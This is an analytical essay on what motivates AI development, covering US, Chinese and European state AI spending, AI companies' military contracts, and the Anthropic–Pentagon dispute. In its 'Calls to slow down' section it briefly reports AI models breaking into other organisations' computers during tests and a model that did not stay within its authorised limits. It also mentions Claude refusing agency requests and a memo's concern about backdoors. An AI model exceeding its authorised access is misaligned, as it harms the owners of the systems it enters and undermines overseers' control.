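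A bigger problem is that the reports cover periods of different lengths. The latest covers about 30 months, from September 2023 to March 2026. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, described their new data as covering one year, but the 2026 report describes the same data as covering about 20 months. Annual obligations therefore rose from between $405 million and $675 million to about $2.9 billion, a four- to sevenfold increase. The totals, unadjusted for period length, rose nearly elevenfold.

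### Ceilings and commitments

A contract's potential value is the ceiling on what the government can spend under it. In the 2024 data, 226 contracts had a ceiling of exactly $15 million and 25 had one of exactly $30 million. Together they could be worth $4.14 billion, or 91% of the total potential value, but the government had not obligated any money to them. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set each ceiling at the most they had authority to sign for and planned to decide later what to buy.

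By 2026, large companies held the contracts with high ceilings. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate the total, but doesn't give a sum for each. The total probably includes a July 2025 agreement that lets the Army and other defence agencies buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, over ten years. If it does, the agreement accounts for 11% of all potential value in the Brookings data.

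The U.S. Army describes the $10 billion as a maximum, not a commitment. The agreement replaced 75 existing contracts, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025), so part of that maximum covers work the Army was already buying. Actual orders can be far smaller. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) found only one current order, for $70 million, under an agreement for Maven, a military system that uses AI to help find targets.

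The trade publication Executive Gov put the ten largest defence AI awards of fiscal 2025 at a combined $38.3 billion. That would be 42% of the Brookings total, but the two lists were compiled separately and use different definitions of AI. One award on the Executive Gov list is a cybersecurity agreement for the Treasury.

Obligated money is a better guide to what the government has chosen to buy. Denford and colleagues don't give defence's share of it in their text, but their other figures set a lower limit. Civilian agencies' contracts have a potential value of only about $1.1 billion. Even if those agencies had committed all of it, defence would account for the other $6.1 billion of the $7.2 billion obligated, or 85%. So federal AI contracts are mainly military even without counting money that may never be spent.

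Defence's lead is much smaller by number of contracts. It has 1,319 of the 1,743, or 76%. Its average contract could be worth about $69 million, compared with less than $3 million for the average civilian one. Civilian agencies are trying AI fairly often, but in small amounts.

### What a keyword search misses

Defence accounts for around 60% of all federal contract spending, because civilian departments spend most of their money on benefits and grants. Any study of contracts will therefore make the government look more military than it is. Even so, a defence share of 85% or more for AI contracts is well above the usual 60%.

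Research grants are the most important omission on the civilian side. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that civilian agencies spent about $1.8 billion on AI research in fiscal 2023, more than two and a half times the total of $675 million in obligations that Larson and colleagues found for roughly the same year. If all of that $675 million had been for defence, adding the civilian research would cut the military share to about 27%. But this would still leave out much of the Pentagon's own research. The Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2024 was also about $1.8 billion, so a fuller count for those years might have shown fairly similar amounts of civilian and military spending.

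Secret work biases the data in the other direction, because a commercial database cannot include the classified AI contracts of intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The search also misses contracts described as "machine learning" or "computer vision" rather than AI. It misses weapons contracts too if they describe only an aircraft or a missile and not the AI in its software. But it counts the full value of a contract for a large computer system if the description mentions AI once.

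Larson and colleagues wrote that the way to find the government's real strategy is to follow the money, and concluded that the strategy was clearly focused on defence. Their data support this for AI contracts, but not for federal support of AI as a whole.

### The Pentagon's 2027 request

The Pentagon's AI budget would be far larger if Congress approved the administration's fiscal 2027 request. The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. That is more than the $52.9 billion requested for the Pentagon's most critical munitions.

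Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion would go to an "AI Arsenal" over several years. The department wants its own supercomputers in secure data centres, plus commercial computing capacity it could use when needed. The intelligence agencies would also use the Arsenal. The department says the purpose is to win an AI arms race. Another $6.8 billion would add AI to existing equipment and office systems, $2.3 billion would pay for Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion would pay for AI research.

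Research is only about 4% of the request. The Pentagon mostly wants to buy computers and run models that private companies have already developed. Not all of the money would go towards the power to attack or defend, because the $6.8 billion covers business activities as well as military ones. The department also mentions health care as a possible use of AI.

It is unclear how much the Arsenal would cost and when the money would be spent. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* both report a request of $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion request under a separate budget line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which received nothing in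 2025 or 2026. Both requests may be part of the $46.0 billion, but they total only $33.7 billion.

The department also requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems on land, at sea and in the air. A year earlier it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The budget of one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Not all of this is AI spending, because a person can fly a drone remotely without AI.

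The AI and autonomy requests could overlap, so adding them might count some money twice. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion under next-generation technology and autonomy. Of that, MeriTalk lists $46 billion for AI infrastructure separately from $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance programme. The programme's $39.2 billion for autonomous systems is part of the $54.0 billion. Its other $14.4 billion, for stopping enemy drones, is not included.

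The largest parts of the two requests are therefore separate. The remaining $12.5 billion of the AI request and $14.8 billion of the autonomy request could overlap, for instance where the Pentagon is adding AI to an uncrewed ship. At most, all $12.5 billion would be counted twice, so the combined request is between $100.0 billion and $112.5 billion.

### What Congress has enacted

As of early December 2026, Congress had not approved any money for the AI Arsenal. The administration put the whole $46.0 billion in the mandatory part of its request, which depends on a reconciliation bill. It put only the remaining $12.5 billion for AI and command networks in the regular budget. The $39.2 billion for autonomous systems was also in the mandatory part.

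According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said it had used the mandatory request both to fund things that needed "kind of a one-time plus up" and to gain flexibility over when to commit the money. House appropriators called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials that he would put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request.

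If Calvert is right about how to fund a priority, the administration's choice suggests that the Arsenal mattered less to it than the programmes in the regular budget. But the administration also put most of Golden Dome, one of the president's favourite projects, in the mandatory request. It may simply have expected a Republican majority to pass the bill, since Congress had approved about $150 billion for defence this way a year earlier.

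That route is now closing. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to have no way forward and that the two chambers still had not agreed on total spending. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracts once they take control of Congress. It also describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will have to operate on a stopgap budget for the whole year.

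The Senate Appropriations Committee has offered to move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular budget. Its draft includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. MeriTalk names Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions among the programmes that would benefit, but does not name the AI Arsenal.

The request is good evidence that the administration wants AI for military power. It is weaker evidence about the American government as a whole, because Congress has so far preferred to pay for missiles and aircraft.

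### Three denominators

The same budgets can make defence look like nearly all of American AI or very little of it.

| Comparison | Billions of dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in federal AI contracts, by potential value | 90.7 of 91.8 | about 99% |
| AI and command networks in the whole defence request | 58.5 of 1,450 | about 4% |
| The same request against four technology companies' planned investment | 58.5 against 725 | about 8% |

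The first comparison shows what the federal government buys through AI contracts. It supports the reading that power is the government's largest motive as a customer. Counting only obligated money lowers the figure to between 85% and 100%, which still supports that reading.

In the second comparison, AI makes up 4% of what the Pentagon would spend, and without the Arsenal the figure would be only about 1% of the regular defence request. The 4% is evidence of how important AI is to the armed forces, but it has little bearing on why anyone builds AI. A small share of a military budget doesn't make a project less military. The Manhattan Project, whose purpose was to build a bomb, cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War.

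The third comparison, with private investment, is the most relevant to the claim that AI as a whole exists mainly for power. Measured by money alone, American AI is overwhelmingly private. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, by a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

The 8% is a rough figure. Some of the companies' investment is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and some of it is outside the United States. The Pentagon's request covers a different year, and the Arsenal money would last for several years. If the Pentagon spread that $46.0 billion evenly over four years, the request would come to $24 billion a year, or about 3% of the companies' investment.

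Defence money on this scale could be a necessary motive only for projects that would nearly break even without it. If military customers would cover 8% of a data centre's cost, the owner would need their money to justify building it only if other customers would cover between 92% and 100%. Some projects may be that close to breaking even, but probably not most of them.

The comparison also leaves out the military value of privately funded models, so a government could want AI mainly for power and still spend little on AI.

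### China's military purchases and state funds

China does not publish a budget for military AI, so foreign researchers estimate its spending from procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 66,000 notices that the Chinese armed forces and state defence companies had published between April and November 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, including autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software that predicts when machines will break down. From these contracts, it estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which was less than 1% of China's official defence budget.

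The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, since the armed forces do not publish their most secret purchases. It is also old, and a later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards in 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different methods, so their counts cannot be compared to measure growth. The later study is more useful for showing who the suppliers are. Of the 338 organisations that had won more than one award, nearly three-quarters were companies or institutes outside the traditional defence sector that reported no state ownership.

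Estimates of the civilian share are very uncertain. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, also at Georgetown, estimated that the Chinese government had spent between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion on civilian AI research and development in 2018, and between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion on military AI research and development. The military share could therefore have been anywhere from 5% to 61%. Civilian research probably received more, but the estimates do not rule out the opposite. They are evidence against the idea, common in Washington at the time, that Beijing was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

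The Chinese state also invests in AI companies directly. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman traced about $184 billion that government venture funds put into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages nearly $8 billion a year, several times the 2021 estimate of military purchases. In January 2025, Beijing added a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion.

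Most of this money looks like industrial policy, because the funds buy stakes in companies in the hope that they will grow. However, no public source divides the money between civilian and military uses, and many of the companies could not do so themselves because their technology is dual-use. Some of them sell facial recognition to the police, and under Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, an investment that is civilian now may later serve the military.

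Comparing Chinese and American public spending can also mislead. American start-ups raise most of their money from private investors, so the federal government has less reason to fund them, and its AI budget is disproportionately military. In China the state does more of the investing, which adds a large civilian-looking sum to public spending. The United States would therefore look more militaristic than China on public spending alone, even if both countries put the same share of their total AI investment into weapons.

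### Europe

Judged by the European Union's own budget, Europe's public spending on AI looks almost entirely civilian. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes, and the law that set up the main research programme in 2021 limited it to civil uses. The European Defence Fund also spends roughly €1 billion a year, but on all kinds of military research, from armoured vehicles to radar. Even if the whole fund went to AI, defence would receive only about half of the EU's AI spending.

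National budgets fund most of Europe's military AI but seldom list it separately. In June 2025, however, the British government promised £2 billion for its civilian AI plan and more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that will use AI to connect sensors with weapons. Defence would receive about a third of that total. Its true share could be higher, because the armed forces buy AI in many other programmes, or lower, because British universities and hospitals also pay for AI from their ordinary budgets.

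## What AI companies do: revenue, military contracts and politics

Private companies pay for most AI, so the claim about motive is largely about them. If they build AI mainly for offensive and defensive power, military customers should matter a great deal to them, and they should sometimes give up profit to gain that power.

### Military contracts and revenue

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for prototypes to use in fighting and office work. The contract had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the start. A month later Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI won agreements with the same ceiling.

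| Company | Government money | Annual revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million Pentagon ceiling | over $40 billion (rate in August 2026) | about 0.5% |
| Anthropic | $200 million Pentagon ceiling | over $65 billion (rate in July 2026) | about 0.3% |
| Palantir | $2.4 billion from all governments | $4.5 billion (2025) | about 54% |

The Business Times reported OpenAI's revenue rate. Anthropic's comes from Reuters, which cited one unnamed source, and Palantir's figures come from its published results.

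The two small shares are rough estimates, because Anthropic's agreement covers two years and the Pentagon may never spend the full amount. But the contract ceilings were larger relative to revenue when the companies signed. OpenAI was then earning about $10 billion a year, so its contract could have been worth 2% of that.

The shares also leave out revenue that depends indirectly on the Pentagon. In March 2026 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that a government ban could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. His estimate covered sales to ordinary businesses that also supply the armed forces. The Pentagon could therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue by far more than the value of its own purchases.

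Still, a military customer worth 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue does not explain why investors put tens of billions of dollars into the company. Judged by sales, military power is neither the largest motive nor a necessary one for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is much closer to being the largest for Palantir, though Palantir's government customers include health services. It is closer still for Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons and earned about $1 billion in revenue in 2024, nearly all of it from defence. The claim that companies build AI to project power therefore fits Palantir and Anduril best, but neither develops frontier models. Palantir's software runs models that other companies built, including Anthropic's.

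### Company rules on military use

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. By December it had agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones.

Meta's licence for Llama, a model that anyone can download, also forbade military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from an older version of Llama despite the ban.

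After thousands of its employees protested against its work on Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI.

Anthropic wrote looser rules for the military than for the public. By January 2026, the military rules permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

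All four companies moved toward military work, and each had commercial, political and patriotic reasons to do so. Their conduct is good evidence that they became willing to supply military power, but not that they built AI for that purpose. A company that wanted to arm the state from the start would probably not have begun by banning military use. The early bans may have been meant to recruit idealistic engineers, but in that case the companies were putting recruitment ahead of military sales.

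Some of those engineers still object. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, and it might have dismissed them for similar protests over any other cause. In February 2026 more than 100 Google workers asked for limits on military use of the company's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

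### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. The contract terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military typed into Claude.

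In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he judged current models too unreliable to run them, though he supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

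The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That arrangement would be alarming during a missile attack. Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

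On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he didn't, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. He refused publicly on the 26th.

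The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Defence officials reportedly suspected that Amodei had aimed his statement partly at engineers in rival companies, and feared it would make those companies harder to deal with.

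OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI claimed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It planned to keep its models in the cloud and run its own software to check how the Pentagon used them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI said this gave it more guardrails than Anthropic had, and it told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

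On paper, the Pentagon let OpenAI limit much the same uses that it had refused to let Anthropic restrict. The important difference may have been that OpenAI's contract started from what the law allows, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts six days later, and the courts reached opposite results on the same basic facts.

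| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic influence the model? | Not after delivery | Yes, by how it trained the model |
| Main reason the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
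| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 2 March, Michael wrote a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cyber defence. The memo also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, a concern related to secret loyalties. But the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models.

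The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the ban, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI in wartime, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company did nothing more to the model. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

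Some of that evidence looks weaker in the California record. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently asked a contractor about one military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation.

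The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling could apply far beyond AI. It asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send unprotected staff into a war zone.

For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but an injunction from the California court still blocks the broader ban. Contractors must remove Claude only if Pentagon contracting officers tell them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's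 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who held power over whom

Trump shut Anthropic out of much of the federal government in one afternoon, while Parliament took 85 years to bring the East India Company under control. A court later undid part of what Trump did. The government put the most pressure on Anthropic by threatening other companies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

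Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than Hegseth implied when he spoke of a veto. It could not switch off or alter a model that the military already had, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic could refuse to sign, but OpenAI was ready to take its place.

Anthropic's position improved in April, when it had a model, Mythos, that the government could not easily replace. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Companies that refuse government demands can now lose contracts, but if one company's lead over its rivals grew large enough, its refusal could block what the government wanted to do.

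The dispute also offers evidence of the government's motives, but the courts disagree about what those were, and officials may have had both. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the government acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, the punishment is fairly strong evidence that officials value unrestricted military use of AI. If the California court is right that officials wanted to punish a critic, the punishment is better evidence of how a government might weaken a check on its own power than of its military aims.

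Anthropic's refusal counts against the idea that it seeks military power above all. The company risked billions of dollars and its work with the armed forces to keep two limits. But it was already selling the government tools for intelligence and cyber operations, and the refusal may have won it customers and recruits.

### What founders have said about control

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The suit led to the release of private emails, which are better evidence of motive than speeches because the writers were trying to persuade one another rather than the public.

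In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk later wrote that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress because he feared what would happen if it won.

By 2017 the founders also feared each other. They were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it, though he said this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned him that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Sutskever noted that Musk worried about an AI dictatorship under Hassabis, and argued that they should not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email, he asked Altman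 how the project connected to Altman's political goals.

This fits the corporate security dilemma almost exactly. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly from fear of Google, former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The emails are mainly about who would control AI, and little in them is about armies, so they are more relevant to the consequence claim than to the motive claim. Money also mattered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself in a private journal, also released in the suit, what would get him to a billion dollars.

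Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, comes much closer to the motive claim. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley wasted its talent on consumer apps and has a duty to help defend the country. They expect AI to take over much of the deterrent role of nuclear weapons, and warn that adversaries will not wait while Americans debate the ethics. Karp told investors in 2025 that Palantir exists partly "to scare enemies and, on occasion, kill them." This message also helps Palantir win business, since it earns most of its revenue from governments, but Karp was making the case for military work when it was unpopular in his industry.

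Amodei wants some of the same power but fears how it could be abused. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, then offer AI's benefits to countries that join them. In January 2026 he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies themselves, and listed AI companies among the possible abusers. He also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it gave up more than its Pentagon contract could have paid, partly to preserve an American advantage. Those firms might also have used Claude to build competing models, so cutting them off may have helped Anthropic commercially too.

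### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in the evaluators. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had itself delayed a model.

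These companies had commercial reasons to welcome rules. If outside evaluators and other precautions cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A slowdown could also help the leading companies keep their lead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had recently broken into other organisations' computers during tests, so both companies had reason to look careful before regulators stepped in.

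Some of the companies' restraint cost them money. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, announced a wider pause in September and shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. For a model that would earn $20 billion a year, a two-week delay means roughly $770 million in lost sales. But a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too.

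Anthropic's policy on pausing reveals more about its motives. In February it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Like the defensive state in the earlier game, it would not stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that outside evaluators could make a joint pause easier by confirming to rivals that a company had stopped.

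### AI Now's case against the largest firms

The AI Now Institute doubts that it matters much which AI company behaves best. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that the industry's preference for ever larger models benefits the companies that already own the data, the computers and the routes to customers. Start-ups rent computing from those companies and take their investment, so cloud providers profit whichever model wins. They may even do well after a crash, because they would keep the data centres. The institute also argues that companies use talk of an arms race with China to win subsidies and avoid regulation. On this account, companies often talk about power when they want profit, which is evidence against the narrow claim that their motive for building AI is to project power.

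A standard way to measure concentration is to square each firm's percentage share of a market and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Market | Largest firms | Score from these firms alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, by chip designer, early 2026 | Nvidia over 60% | over 3,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure, late 2025 | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,421 |
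| Business spending on language models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |

The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, the analysts Synergy Research Group and the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in that order. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution. The chip supply is more concentrated than the table shows, because most leading designers depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for its most advanced chipmaking machines.

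The model market is highly concentrated by this measure, but the leaders change quickly. Menlo's estimates put OpenAI at 50% and Anthropic at 12% two years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply entrenches incumbents. But AI Now makes the good point that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so an older tech company collects part of the gain if a challenger succeeds.

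AI Now's doubts about demand have held up less well. In 2025 it described AI as a bubble with no profitable uses in sight. Revenue has since multiplied, though that doesn't mean AI is profitable. AI Now also welcomed the antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but the courts have done less than it hoped. Meta won its case in November 2025, and the judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become competitors.

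### Money in politics

Companies and their founders also buy political influence. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI rules and wants a single national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman, his wife and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its largest donors. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into committees of its own, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

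These sums come to $210 million, slightly more than the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. They were early totals in an election year, so the final figure is probably higher. Spending on federal lobbying is smaller. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

The donors disagree about what they want, so some of the money cancels out. This gives some protection against rule by the industry as a whole, but it doesn't protect a politician who angers the richer side. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. In his leaked memo, Amodei claimed that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported the president. The donation is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

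### Whether market power is coercive power

Defenders of the companies reply that a large market share differs from power over people. Nvidia can charge high prices, but it can't tax, imprison or conscript people. Its customers can design their own chips, as Google and Amazon have done, and governments can regulate it or block its exports. The Anthropic dispute supports this reply, since the state made the threats.

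The reply is weaker for goods that customers can't quickly replace. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. No court or parliament had ordered Microsoft to do this. Many people approved of the decision, but Microsoft could use the same ability for a worse purpose. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, which again suggests that a supplier's power depends on how many others can provide the same service.

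It also depends on how long the move takes. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security, yet he required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

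## How states use AI in war and in domestic surveillance

The Pentagon could not drop Claude at once because American forces were already using it, but their use of it is poor evidence of why anyone built it. Purchases by Chinese police forces, which researchers can trace, are better evidence that states drive AI development to gain power.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it curbs unrest, and whether the purchases lead firms to develop more AI. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these by place and date with contracts that police and other public security agencies had signed with facial recognition firms, which they found in a government database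 of nearly three million contracts. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

Places with more unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This correlation alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police technology.

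Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether protests cause cities to buy facial recognition. Suppose people in two similar cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, but a storm keeps them indoors in one of them. If only the dry city has a protest, and only the dry city then buys facial recognition, the protest is the most likely reason. The researchers predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after the unrest that this prediction explained. That estimate depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data. Over 100 divisions, the median was 0.24, which is closer to the result of the simple comparison.

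The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This suggests they bought the technology to use it, not just to show their superiors that they had responded to the unrest.

The police bought facial recognition where they expected trouble, which makes it harder to tell whether it reduced later unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether it weakened the effect of weather that usually brings more unrest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and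 schools, made no clear difference.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Something other than facial recognition could have kept the well-equipped places calm, because the amount of the technology, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance. In average weather, having more of it was associated with almost no change in unrest.

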